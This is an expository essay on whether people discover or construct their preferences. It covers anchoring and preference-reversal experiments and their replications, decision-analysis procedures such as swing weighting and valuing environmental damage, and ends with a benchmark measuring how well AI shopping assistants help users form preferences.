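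A single answer can't show whether a person found a preference or made one, so experimenters give people different starting points and compare their later answers. Suppose two people with the same tastes hear an unpleasant new sound. An experimenter asks one whether she would hear it again for 10 cents, and the other whether she would for 50. If both have a definite dislike of the sound, the questions may skew the prices they first ask for hearing it again, but those prices should move closer together as they hear it more often. If they invent their first prices, they have nothing to correct them against, and the prices may stay apart. A preference that already existed should also survive a change of question, so a person should rank two things the same way whether she chooses between them or prices each one.

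Neither test is conclusive. People may arrive at similar prices because they copy one another, and a badly designed question may distort a definite preference every time somebody asks it.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic noticed in the 1960s that people treat gambles differently in different tasks. When people chose between gambles, they went mainly by the chances of winning and losing. When they put a price on a gamble, they went mainly by the sums of money. In 1971 the two psychologists used this difference to design pairs of bets in which many people would choose one bet but set a higher price on the other. They later repeated the experiment with gamblers on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. Slovic gives this pair from the casino, where each chip was worth 25 cents:

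| | Possible win | Possible loss | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 12 chips (11 chances in 12) | 24 chips (1 in 12) | 9 chips |
| Riskier bet | 79 chips (2 chances in 12) | 5 chips (10 in 12) | 9 chips |

The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but about 88 per cent set a higher minimum selling price on the riskier bet, including 87 per cent of those who had chosen the safer one.

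Such a person can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose she prefers the safer bet but prices it at 8 chips and the riskier bet at 12. If she will trade at those prices, an experimenter can sell her the riskier bet for 12 chips, let her swap it for the safer one, and buy that from her for 8. She has then lost 4 chips and owns neither bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that some people stuck to their answers and kept losing money this way.

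The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit these results. They listed thirteen possible flaws, including that the experimenters were psychologists, which might have made participants behave oddly. They paid people according to their answers, let them say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted. Other economists raised the stakes or put the cash on a desk in front of the participants, and still found many reversals.

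In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman looked for the cause of these reversals by adding a sure payment between a person's two prices, such as 10 chips in the example. If the bettor would rather have 10 chips than the riskier bet, she overpriced that bet when she asked for 12. If she would rather have the safer bet than 10 chips, she underpriced it at 8. If she prefers the riskier bet to 10 chips, and 10 chips to the safer bet, her choices themselves are circular. Only 10 per cent of the reversals were circular. In nearly two thirds, people had simply overpriced the riskier bet.

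Slovic explains this by compatibility. A person answering in money pays more attention to the part of the option stated in money. With nonmonetary prizes, such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, the rate of reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent. The same explanation covers options without risk. Offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74 per cent of participants chose the earlier payment, but 75 per cent put a higher price on the later one.

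An older explanation was that people start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it down enough. This explanation now looks weaker because *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (2025) reports no evidence that people adjust in one direction from a starting number.

Preference reversals are compatible with both hypotheses, since a bettor with a definite preference for the safer bet may be bad at pricing. Slovic and his colleagues warned against assuming that choices show a person's true preferences and that only prices are biased. The task was also mostly familiar to the bettors, who knew what money was and what a chance of 11 in 12 meant. Only the request for a minimum selling price was new to them.

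### Prices for a sound nobody had priced before

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) came closer to testing new goods, though its first experiment used familiar ones. The researchers showed 55 business students six products, such as wine and a cordless keyboard, and asked whether they would buy each at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the most they would pay, knowing they might really have to buy. Students whose number, or "anchor", was in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet the students largely agreed on the order of the keyboard and a cordless trackball, with more than 95 per cent valuing the keyboard more.

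A student may have trouble predicting how much she will use a keyboard. To remove this uncertainty, the researchers used an unpleasant sound, a high-pitched scream that participants heard for 30 seconds before they priced it. The sound had no market price, and people do not tire of it or get used to it much. The researchers asked some of the 132 participants whether they would listen to it again if paid 10 cents, and others whether they would if paid 50 cents. They asked a third group neither question.

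Each participant then named, nine times, the lowest payment she would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. After each answer, a computer drew a price at random. If it was higher than hers, she heard the sound and received the computer's price. If it was lower, she didn't hear the sound and wasn't paid. This gave her a reason to state her true minimum, because asking for more could only make her miss deals she would have liked.

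People who had started with a price of 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, and those who started with 10 cents asked for 40. The group with no starting price asked for 44. All three groups wanted more for longer sounds, in about the same proportions. Prices fell a little with practice, but the gap between the groups did not close over the nine trials. One reason may be that a high starting price limits what a person can learn. The 50-cent group turned down more deals and so heard the sound 2.8 times on average, compared with 4.5 times for the 10-cent group.

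In a version with longer sounds and higher payments, the order of the sounds had a large effect. Half of the 90 participants began with the shortest sound and half with the longest.

| Length of sound | Average price, shortest first | Average price, longest first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

The two groups' first prices were fairly close, at $3.78 and $5.16, although one group's first sound was six times as long as the other's. Each group then adjusted its later prices sensibly from its first one, and the two groups ended up pricing every sound differently.

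Another experiment compared the influence of early and late anchors. Forty-four participants heard three different unpleasant sounds, with anchors of 10, 50 and 90 cents in rising or falling order. By the third sound everyone had met all three anchors, yet those who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents, while those who had started at 90 asked for 63. If participants had treated the anchors as information, they should have drawn the same conclusion from either order.

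Ariely and colleagues call this pattern "coherent arbitrariness". In their account, a person begins with a range of prices that seem acceptable. If the first offer falls inside that range, something irrelevant may determine whether she accepts, and her answer then becomes a precedent for later choices. For example, someone who has agreed to pay $25 for an average wine will pay at least that for a rare one. Someone who saw only her later, consistent choices would think she had known her values all along.

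Some of those values may have existed before the experiment. After pricing the long sounds, participants ranked 300 seconds of the sound among other nuisances. On average it ranked second worst of eleven, behind narrowly missing a bus and ahead of buying spoiled milk, and the anchor made no detectable difference to its rank. So people seem to have known roughly how bad the sound was, but not how to put a dollar value on it.

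The problem also arises without money. In the last experiment, 59 people tasted a mixture of vinegar and a sports drink and heard the scream. The researchers asked half whether they would prefer a medium cup of the drink or one minute of the sound, and asked the other half the same question about three minutes. The first group would later put up with an average of 82 seconds of the sound to avoid the drink, and the second group with 162. Although participants had just experienced both the drink and the sound, they had no fixed rate for trading one for the other.

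These experiments used the goods that were closest to new, though the participants had experienced other loud noises and sour drinks. The experiments lasted about half an hour or less, so they do not show whether an arbitrary first price would still matter a week later.

### Repeating the anchoring experiments

*One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated the first sound experiment with 116 students in Bologna. Those with the 50-cent anchor asked for 25 cents on average and those with the 10-cent anchor asked for 20, a difference of 29 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the original. The difference was not statistically significant. Both studies counted every price above 100 cents as 101, because higher prices had no further effect on the outcome. Without this adjustment, the two averages in Bologna were almost identical.

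The psychologists Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson argued on their blog, Data Colada, that this was not a failed replication. In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (2013), they pointed out that nearly half of the Bologna prices were 10 cents or less. A low anchor can hardly lower such prices, and rounding to the nearest 5 cents hides small differences. In percentage terms, the results were compatible with both no effect and an effect larger than the original. Simonsohn also regularly repeats the experiment in class with familiar goods, once with tickets to see the comedian Jerry Seinfeld, and the post presents these repeats as successes.

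Other attempts have had mixed results. In 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. In *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) contrast these inconsistent results with the reliable effect of anchors on factual estimates, such as guesses about how many African countries belong to the United Nations.

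Small samples may explain part of the disagreement. When an experiment has little chance of detecting a true effect, its significant results tend to exaggerate that effect, because only unusually large differences reach significance. Li, Weigel and colleagues (2025), in *Underpowered studies and exaggerated effects*, repeated a study in which an anchor had raised people's bids by 31 per cent. They designed the new study to have a 96 per cent chance of detecting an effect, compared with 46 per cent for the original. Bids rose by only 3.4 per cent, and the true effect could plausibly be between a fall of 3.4 per cent and a rise of 10 per cent. People were bidding on technologies for managing water runoff from their homes, according to FORRT's *A field experiment to estimate the effects of anchoring and framing*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. Few residents are likely to have had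 a price in mind for these.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* (Schley and Weingarten, 2026), the largest review so far, combines 2,601 results from all kinds of judgement. On average, high and low anchors moved answers apart by about 0.8 standard deviations, an effect that remained large after corrections for unpublished failures. But it was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number and when people had money at stake, the conditions that made the 2003 experiments so striking.

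The replications deserve more weight than the original for another reason. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026) reports that a journal withdrew a different paper, which Ariely co-wrote in 2002, after the Data Colada team found signs that someone had tampered with its data. Ariely accepted that those data could not be trusted and said it would take time to find out what had happened. The article contains no allegations about the anchoring experiments, but the data from the first experiment with sounds are lost, so nobody can recheck them.

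Random numbers therefore probably influence the prices people give less than the original studies suggested. But this does not show that people find their prices rather than make them up. A resident who ignores an anchor because she can see that it is arbitrary may still make up her bid for a runoff system, based on something the experimenters did not vary.

### Attributes that look better as one option pulls ahead

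People may also shift their preferences without an outside influence such as an anchor, simply in order to reach a decision. *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* (Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak, 2004) proposes a model of this process in which a decision is a network of connected units that stand for the options and their attributes. Units that fit together raise each other's activity, and rival units lower it. The links work in both directions, so a short commute counts in favour of a job, and leaning towards that job makes a short commute seem more important. Activity spreads until the network settles into a stable state with one option well ahead.

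A simplified calculation shows how this could magnify a small difference. Suppose one job starts with a lead of *L*₀, and the person's ratings shift in its favour by a fraction *c* of its current lead, where *c* is less than 1. The lead stops growing when

*L* = *L*₀ + *cL*, which means *L* = *L*₀ / (1 − *c*)

If the first lead is 1 point and *c* is 0.5, the lead grows to 1.5, then 1.75, and settles at 2. If *c* is 0.8, it settles at 5. An exact tie stays a tie, but any accidental nudge would grow in the same way and determine which option the person ends up clearly preferring.

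To test the model, the researchers asked 80 students to rate features of jobs, such as commutes, offices, holidays and salaries, and to say how much each mattered. The students then chose between offers from two companies. Splendor offered a private office and a short commute, while Bonnie's Best offered higher pay and longer holidays. The researchers placed one company in a lively part of town and the other in a dull industrial area. The location swayed most people, and 92 per cent chose Splendor when it was in the lively area.

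When the students rated everything again afterwards, they valued the good points of their chosen job more than they had at the start, and those of the other job less. Those who chose Splendor now cared more about offices and commutes, although having good restaurants nearby does not make an office more private. Simon and colleagues call these changes "coherence shifts".

In the free-choice studies described earlier, people changed their ratings after choosing, but the model implies that the change should start before the choice. In a second experiment, without the difference in location, the researchers told another 80 students to hold off deciding because one of the companies might be bought out. While they waited, the students rated the attributes and then said which way they were leaning. Those leaning towards Bonnie's Best had already made about three quarters of their eventual shift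 in its favour, but those leaning towards Splendor had hardly changed their ratings. The evidence that ratings change before people commit to a choice is therefore clear for only one of the two groups.

Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, then asked how long the shifts last. They had 28 students repeat their ratings a week after choosing. In a second experiment, 82 students made two job choices and gave their last ratings within 15 minutes of the first choice. The table shows how far people's ratings favoured the job they chose, on a scale from −5 to 5.

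| Choice | Before | On deciding | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splendor or Bonnie's Best (one week) | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Splendor or Bonnie's Best (up to 15 minutes) | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Grand Value or Zacks (about 10 minutes) | 0.84 | 1.56 | 1.01 |

After a week, the shift had gone. In the shorter experiment, it had faded for three of the four groups of choosers but not for the largest, the 63 per cent who chose Bonnie's Best in the first task, so the average in the second row has barely fallen. Simon and colleagues have no firm explanation for this exception, but they suggest that people who accept a cubicle and a long commute for more money may think about the choice differently.

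The fading also makes it less likely that careless first ratings only made people's preferences appear to move towards their choices, as they could in the early free-choice experiments. If people had only rated more accurately the second time, their later ratings should have stayed close to the second set instead of returning to the first. A passing mood that affected both the choice and the ratings could still explain the results.

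The students' first ratings already favoured the job they later chose, so on average they were strengthening a weak preference, not reversing one. They were also rating familiar attributes, such as commute and salary, in new combinations for imaginary jobs. Simon and colleagues expect shifts to last longer when an attribute itself is new, as when a first-time parent compares baby strollers, but they did not test this. If they are right, a preference that someone makes up may soon disappear unless it concerns a new attribute, in which case it may become her standing view.

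### Discovering a preference through practice

In 1996 Plott, who had tried and failed to eliminate preference reversals, proposed that people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and a good reason to take care before their choices reflect them. He called this the discovered preference hypothesis. People's first choices in an unfamiliar situation may be impulsive. With experience they learn what they want, and later they learn to expect sensible choices from others. On this view, many experiments that seem to show people inventing preferences tested them before they had enough experience.

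Experiments with repeated trading give the hypothesis some support. According to Slovic's review, preference reversals persisted in one experimental market and in a study that took money from people who chose inconsistently. But two pairs of researchers (Chu and Chu, and Cox and Grether) eventually eliminated the reversals by combining repetition and feedback with harsh penalties for inconsistency.

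It is less clear what the participants learned. Someone who chooses the safer bet but prices the riskier one higher can become consistent by changing either her prices or her choice. She can tell from the penalty that her answers don't match, but not which of them to change. She may discover what she wanted all along, or she may just learn to remember her last answer and stick to it.

Markets can also bring people's valuations together without anyone discovering a preference. In 2003 the economists Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden described a "shaping" effect, in which traders move their own valuations towards the prices they see. If traders are instead discovering what they want, separate markets that start from different prices should drift towards the same price. If the market shapes their valuations, traders within each market should come to agree, but prices should still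 differ between markets.

Ariely and colleagues ran such a test with 53 students, who bid in eight small groups to be paid for hearing the scream. In each round, the three lowest bidders heard it and received the amount of the fourth-lowest bid. Some groups had started with a 10-cent anchor and others with a one-dollar anchor. Over nine rounds, bids moved closer together within seven of the eight groups, but the gap between the low-anchor and high-anchor groups did not narrow. The average bid for 60 seconds of sound was 67 cents in the low-anchor groups and $2.11 in the high-anchor groups.

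This result favours shaping. A defender of Plott could reply that nine rounds in 25 minutes is very little practice, and that there were few groups. The mixed results of other anchoring studies are another reason for caution. Still, the experiment shows why agreement among traders is poor evidence that they have found their preferences. Someone who watched only one group would have seen its bids settle and might have concluded that its members were learning what the sound was worth to them.

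### What makes a new preference stable

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, take the middle position that people construct preferences when they first encounter a type of product and develop stable ones through experience. A man buying his first baby stroller does not know whether to prefer a heavy one, which may be steadier, or a light one, which will be easier to push. A parent who has owned a heavy stroller knows which she wants and how much the weight matters to her.

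The researchers separated three parts of experience: trying the product, choosing it, and making an effort over the choice. They again used unpleasant sounds, which differed in loudness, length and the number of points they earned towards the participant's pay. The 84 participants began in one of four ways:

- Some only read descriptions of the sounds.
- Some read the descriptions and heard the sounds.
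- Some made easy choices, in which one sound was as loud and as long as the other but earned fewer points.
- Some made hard choices, in which they had to accept a worse sound to earn more points.

Everyone then chose between all 45 pairs of ten new sounds and heard the sound they picked each time. Finally, they divided 100 points among the ten sounds to show which they preferred. The researchers counted how often a participant's choices contradicted this ranking.

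The groups did not differ significantly in their total number of contradictions. Over the 45 choices, however, contradictions became less common in every group except the one that had started with hard choices. Among those who had started by hearing the sounds, they fell from 35 to 21 per cent. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that the hard choices had already largely stabilised people's preferences. But people who had made easy choices felt surer of what they wanted than people who had made hard ones. An easy start seems to have given them confidence without much knowledge of how they would trade loudness against points, so a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether her preference is settled.

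Two further studies used familiar products. In one, 182 students looked at pairs of microwaves, running shoes and other goods, and half of them chose between the products in each pair. Those who chose gave somewhat narrower ranges for how much each attribute mattered, though the difference was only borderline significant. The students were also estimating how much the attributes would matter to an average student, so the study provides little evidence about their own preferences.

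In the other study, 39 students each made 12 choices from sets of three microwaves and then rated all the models. They chose faster as they went along, and the share of choices that contradicted their final ratings fell from 60 per cent in the first half to 49 per cent in the second. Random choices would contradict the ratings about two thirds of the time, so the students were still far from consistent in the second half.

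Contradictions could also become rarer because the final ratings were closer in time to the later choices than to the earlier ones. If a person's tastes had merely drifted during the session, her last choices would still have matched her ratings best. A better test would ask for ratings at several points and compare each set with the choices just before it.

Even real stability does not show that people found their preferences. The researchers measured whether each person's choices were consistent, but her choices could be equally consistent whether she had discovered how much she minded loud sounds or had adopted a rule and kept to it. To tell these apart, the researchers would have to test whether practice led people who began differently to the same trade-offs. Hoeffler and Ariely also note that some tastes change instead of settling. Many people dislike their first beer, start with sweet,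 light ones and later prefer bitter ones. It would be odd to say that practice only revealed a preference for bitterness they already had.

### Preferences for things that do not exist yet

Simonson defended the idea of stable tastes in a 2008 article whose title asks whether a person will like a "medium" pillow. A shopper can hardly tell from the label, and her answer may depend on whether the other pillows are soft or firm, but she may know as soon as she lies down on it. Simonson argued that this immediate reaction can reveal an inherent preference, a disposition that the context did not create. Such a disposition may lie dormant until the right product appears, so a person might already be disposed to like a device that nobody has invented yet.

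The 2003 experiments partly fit this view. People had trouble making an absolute judgement of what a keyboard or a sound was worth in dollars, but their rankings of keyboards and trackballs, and of the sound and other nuisances, were stable. Other results are harder to reconcile with it. Participants who traded the vinegar drink against the scream had tried both, yet a question about one minute or three still affected how much of the sound they would endure.

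James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne replied to Simonson in the same journal that a preference can be both constructed and stable. A stable preference is therefore not always stored or inherent. For example, someone who works out afresh each time which pillow she wants will keep reaching the same answer if she uses the same memories and method.

The disagreement is partly about words. Simonson could count the shopper's sensitive neck as an inherent preference for soft pillows, while his critics could count it as one of the materials she uses to construct a preference. In the terms used here, she derives the preference if her neck and her wish to sleep well determine which pillow she will prefer, even if she has never thought about pillows before.

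Researchers need to identify a disposition in advance, or the idea of inherent preferences explains only that people like some new things. They could measure how people react to pressure on the neck, predict which pillow each person will like, and then present the pillows in different orders and with different labels. If the predictions held regardless of order and label, people would have found a preference they already had. If people with the same reactions settled on different pillows depending on which they tried first, and still disagreed after a month of sleeping on each, they would have made at least part of their preference.

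## Procedures that help a person form a preference

A tenant choosing between two flats with the same rent can't live in both first, and she may want help if neither seems better to her. Decision analysts, who advise people and organisations on difficult choices, have procedures for this. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual from 2009, explains that analysts don't assume their clients start with coherent preferences. The procedure it describes is meant to help clients develop them. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa gave the first complete account of this procedure in 1976.

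Most versions use the additive formula, in which an option's total is the weighted sum of its scores on separate properties. The analyst's main job is to find questions that the tenant can answer and whose answers supply the missing numbers.

### From a list of objectives to a total

The tenant begins by listing what she wants from a flat, but she can easily leave something out. In the manual's example, Fred Jones wants a toaster that browns evenly and won't burn his daughter's fingers, so he buys one that his local shop recommends. At home his wife mentions a friend's toaster with a rack for warming rolls. Fred realises that he settled on his criteria too soon, and takes the toaster back.

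Analysts look for missing objectives by asking why each item is on the list. If the tenant wants to live near a station, she may want a short journey to work, which a flat near her office would also give her. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British officials, advises analysts to list such underlying objectives, because a list of means would disadvantage options that achieve the same end in another way.

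Next, she describes the flats by attributes she can measure. Suppose she cares about her journey to work, traffic at night and sunlight. If one flat were at least as good on all three and better on at least one, she could stop here. Otherwise she needs to decide how much weight to give each attribute.

To work out how much weight a person choosing a flat gives each feature, an analyst asks her to imagine one with the worst level of everything: an hour's journey, 100 cars passing the bedroom each night, and no direct sun. The analyst then asks which of these she would most like to change to its best level. She picks the journey, so that change gets a rating of 100. She thinks an empty street would be 60 per cent as great an improvement, and five hours of sun 40 per cent, so those changes get ratings of 60 and 40. Dividing each rating by their total, 200, gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.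 Analysts call this swing weighting because she compares the swings from worst to best.

| Attribute | Worst to best | Swing | Weight | Flat A (score) | Flat B (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| journey to work | 60 to 10 minutes | 100 | 0.5 | 20 minutes (80) | 40 minutes (40) |
| cars at night | 100 to 0 | 60 | 0.3 | 80 cars (20) | 10 cars (90) |
| direct sun | 0 to 5 hours | 40 | 0.2 | 2.5 hours (50) | 3 hours (60) |
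| **Total** | | | | **56** | **59** |

Each score is the flat's position on a scale from the worst level (0) to the best (100). A 20-minute journey is four fifths of the way from 60 minutes to 10, so it scores 80. Flat A's total is 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 56, and flat B ranks first with 59.

Asking the person how important each attribute is would be quicker, but her answers could mislead her. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a supplement to the British government's guidance on public spending, gives the example of a family buying a car. Safety is very important to them, but if all the cars are about equally safe, it should hardly affect which one they buy.

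The same mistake could make the tenant choose the wrong flat. Suppose she decides to look only at flats between 20 and 40 minutes from work. The swing is now 20 minutes instead of 50, so she lowers its rating from 100 to 40, and its weight falls to 0.29. Flat A's journey is now the shortest in the range and scores 100, while flat B's is the longest and scores 0. Flat B still wins with the new weights, by 56 to 51. If she had kept the old weights because her journey matters most to her, flat A would have won by 66 to 39, even though neither her tastes nor the flats had changed.

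The scoring also gives every minute saved the same value. To check whether this fits the tenant, the analyst can ask her which journey time is halfway in value between 60 minutes and 10. She might say 40, because cutting the journey from 60 minutes to 40 matters as much to her as cutting it from 40 to 10. A 40-minute journey would then score 50 instead of 40, and flat B's lead would grow from 3 points to about 6.

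Sometimes a client can't compare two swings and says "it depends". The Government Analysis Function warns analysts not to ignore this answer, since it may mean that the attributes don't contribute separately, as the additive formula requires them to. The tenant might say that how much she minds the cars depends on whether the bedroom faces the street. She could then replace the number of cars with what she minds, the noise inside the bedroom.

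### Surprises and revisions

The tenant's ratings imply that an empty street and five hours of sun are together worth as much to her as the shorter journey, since 60 + 40 = 100. The analyst can check this by asking her to choose between two imaginary flats, one ten minutes from work but dark and on a busy road, the other an hour away but sunny and quiet. If she clearly prefers one of them, either a rating is wrong or the ratings can't simply be added together.

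The result may also surprise her. If she had expected to prefer flat A, she might realise that her list left out how close it is to her friends. Or she might find nothing missing and decide that its pretty kitchen had impressed her too much. She can revise the numbers or her first impression. The manual tells analysts to repeat the steps until the model is "requisite", meaning good enough for the decision at hand.

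A last check is to change the numbers slightly. If she had rated the empty street 50 instead of 60, flat A would have won by 57.9 to 57.4. Few people could confidently say that an empty street is worth 60 to them rather than 50, so her answers don't really settle the choice. In the government supplement's example, one option leads another by 85 to 78.5, but modestly changing the weights puts it behind, 82.5 to 83.

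Whether she derived her preference for flat B therefore depends on where the 60 came from. She derived it if she already minded traffic that much, perhaps after years of living on a main road. But if she could as easily have said 50, she made up the number that decided the result and used arithmetic only to work out what followed from it. Even then, the procedure shows her that the result depended on that number.

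### Putting a value on a polluted lake

Courts and governments sometimes need to know what a clean lake is worth in money, for example to decide how much a polluter should pay. Economists often use contingent valuation, which usually means asking people in a survey how much they would pay for an improvement or to avoid damage. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, argue that people can care strongly about a lake without having any sum of money in mind. People are used to pricing groceries and, to a lesser extent, houses, but they have no practice pricing wilderness.

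In a 1979 experiment, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people how many times more or less serious for society a death from a particular cause was than a standard loss of money. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. If people had valued deaths in dollars, the second group's multiples should have been 100 times as large, but they were almost the same. The first group rated a death caused by alcohol at 0.91 times its standard, or about $910,000, and the second group rated it at 0.89 times, or about $8,900. The groups also largely agreed on how 34 causes of death compared with one another. As with the unpleasant sounds and arbitrary anchors, people's comparisons were much more consistent than their dollar values.

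Other surveys found that Toronto residents would pay almost as much to clean up the lakes in a small part of Ontario as to clean up all the lakes in the province. In a study of air quality, 35 per cent of respondents refused to name a price or said zero, even though they indicated on other scales that they valued cleaner air highly. Gregory and colleagues suspect that many people refuse because they don't think they should pay for damage somebody else caused.

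They propose building the value roughly as the tenant built hers. For a spill in Lake Michigan, an analyst would meet between three and ten groups of three to seven people, such as environmental campaigners and local business owners, and ask what the damage means to them. Dead fish might mean ugly beaches, lost fishing jobs and less genetic diversity. Experts would then estimate the facts, such as the number of dead fish per acre of beach, so people could express their values without learning the science. The groups would rate and weight the losses, and the analyst would check their answers for consistency. If someone said one change was twice as good as a second, and the second four times as good as a third, the analyst would ask whether the first was eight times as good as the third.

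The points are then converted to dollars, using a loss whose price is known. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the total damage comes to 80 points, of which 2 are for fish that a fishery would have sold for $50,000. Each point is then worth $25,000, and the total damage is $2 million. This method uses people's comparisons, which seem fairly reliable, and takes the dollar value from a market. But if the groups had given the fishery's loss 1 point instead of 2, the dollar total would have almost doubled. Gregory and colleagues therefore advise making the conversion at several places in the model.

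Gregory and colleagues' method also makes it easier to leave out things that the law treats as irrelevant. People may want more compensation for a spill if they detest the company responsible, and someone who names a single price can't easily subtract that part. But the method replaces a random sample of hundreds or thousands with fewer than 100 people, and different groups may arrive at different totals. Some people also find it repugnant to put any numbers on nature. When Gregory and colleagues wrote, they knew of no one who had used the method to value environmental resources this way.

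### Standards for building a preference

If people had no price for the lake in mind before the interview, an analyst can't check their answer against one, the way a surveyor can check a field's measurements with a better instrument. Gregory and colleagues conclude that we should judge a method by how it helps people reach an answer, including whether it covers everything they care about and keeps facts separate from values.

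In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) call for a "building code", a set of standards for helping people construct preferences. They describe faults that can occur in the process and offer guidelines for reducing them. They add that the standards should depend on the purpose. A shop that wants to predict what hurried customers will buy shouldn't make them deliberate for an hour first, because they won't do that when they shop. A government designing a policy may want to know what people would value after careful thought, even if they seldom give the subject that much thought.

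*Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes how two managers of oyster habitats learned methods for constructing and reconciling their preferences, practised on a familiar decision and then applied the methods to the real one. The aim was to avoid the prominence effect, in which people give the most important attribute more weight when they choose between options than when they adjust one option to match another. The managers' weights seemed free of this effect, but two people are too few to show how well the training would work for others.

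### When the helper shapes the answer

If the tenant forms her preference during the interview, the analyst may influence it. The analyst decides which questions to ask and in what order, and suggests attributes that the tenant might never have mentioned. Even a single question can have lasting effects. Weber and Johnson report that people who answered one question about whether they planned to buy a personal computer were about a third more likely to buy one over the following months. Gregory and colleagues concede that their own method will also affect people's values, and that they can't know exactly how.

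These procedures rely mainly on openness as a safeguard. The analyst records every attribute, rating and weight so that others can see what people took into account. The government guides add an impartial facilitator, who makes sure that a group hears minority views, and a reviewer with no stake in the project. The Government Analysis Function also recommends asking people to rank swings before rating them, because rankings tend to be more repeatable than direct ratings.

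A written record of an analysis can let others check the decision that follows it, as happened in a dispute over nuclear waste in the United States. Analysts ranked five possible sites for storing the waste, and the government department in charge chose the first, third and fifth for further study. Studying two very similar sites at once would be wasteful, so the best combination to study might not be the three top-ranked sites. Keeney did a new analysis to see whether this could justify the department's choice, but it still excluded the fifth-ranked site. Opponents filed 46 lawsuits. A congressional investigation supported the original analysis and criticized how the department had reached its decision.

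The record showed that the decision departed from the analysis, but it couldn't have shown whether other analysts, asking other questions, would have ranked the sites differently. Testing that would require several analysts to work separately with similar groups and compare the weights they obtained. If the weights differed widely, part of each ranking would have come from the analyst.

### Questions, examples and explanations

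Workshops for complex decisions can take two or three days, which is too long for choosing a sweater. Shoppers can now ask an AI assistant instead. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that such assistants rely too much on questions, as though shoppers already knew what they wanted. For example, a new hiker can't say how deep her boot treads should be if she doesn't know that tread depth affects where she can walk safely.

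Their model of shoppers, called CoPref, borrows a distinction from economics between search, experience and credence features:

- For a **search feature**, such as price, a question is enough, because the shopper already has a preference.
- For an **experience feature**, she has to see examples. She may not know which neckline she likes until she has looked at a few.
- For a **credence feature**, she needs an explanation, such as how two fabrics called viscose and lyocell differ.

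Saracay and colleagues tested this idea on 25 people, who imagined buying a sweater and answered questions about ten features. For each feature, they could state a preference, say that they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once. People went on to state a preference 85 per cent of the time after asking for examples and 75 per cent of the time after asking for an explanation. The features they needed help with varied from person to person.

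The researchers recruited participants, most of them young, by word of mouth. They counted any written answer as a preference, and nobody had to choose a sweater afterwards. Someone who had just looked at several necklines may have named one just to fill in the form. No comparison group answered the question twice without help, so some people might have formed a preference anyway.

The researchers then built a benchmark, CoShop, in which AI assistants help simulated shoppers find clothes, films or books. Each shopper starts with preferences about only a few features. If *S*ₜ is the set of features she has a preference about at turn *t*, and *U*ₜ is the set that the assistant's message covers in a suitable way, then

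*S*ₜ₊₁ = *S*ₜ ∪ *U*ₜ

Like the reasoning rules in Broome's account, this procedure only adds preferences. After at most five turns, the assistant recommends five items and the shopper picks one, using only the preferences she has by then. The assistant succeeds if she picks the right item.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3 per cent of the time when it received all of a shopper's preferences at the start, but only 27.6 per cent of the time when it had to help her form them. None of the five models tested, all available by early 2026, did better than 56 per cent in any of the three domains. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0 per cent when questions alone could bring out every preference, but only 27.7 per cent when some features needed examples or explanations. The models asked plenty of questions and showed examples, but none volunteered explanations of technical features.

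Their examples were often incomplete as well. Replacing one model's descriptions with full lists of each item's features raised its success rate from 36 to 46 per cent, so part of the problem was that shoppers hadn't heard about features that would have mattered to them.

The simulated shoppers differ from real ones in some ways. The researchers inferred which book features needed explaining instead of asking anyone. They compared how often a person had chosen books with a given feature to how common that feature was in the catalogue. As a result, all 100 simulated shoppers needed a technical explanation before they could have a preference about the author's name. In the model, one suitable message is also enough to form a preference, and the shopper never changes her mind, which probably makes simulated shoppers easier to help than real ones.

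A more basic limit is that each simulated shopper has a hidden target from the start, taken from something a real person bought or rated highly, and she prefers whatever features that item has. If the target is a green sweater with a round neck, she "forms" a preference for round necks when she sees examples, but she would form the same preference whatever the examples were and whoever showed them. CoPref therefore models how people discover preferences, but not how they invent them. It also leaves out the risk that the helper influences what she wants, because an assistant can fail to bring out one of her preferences but can't change it. A real shopper who sees V-necks first may come to want one, and she may have had no earlier preference that would make this a mistake.
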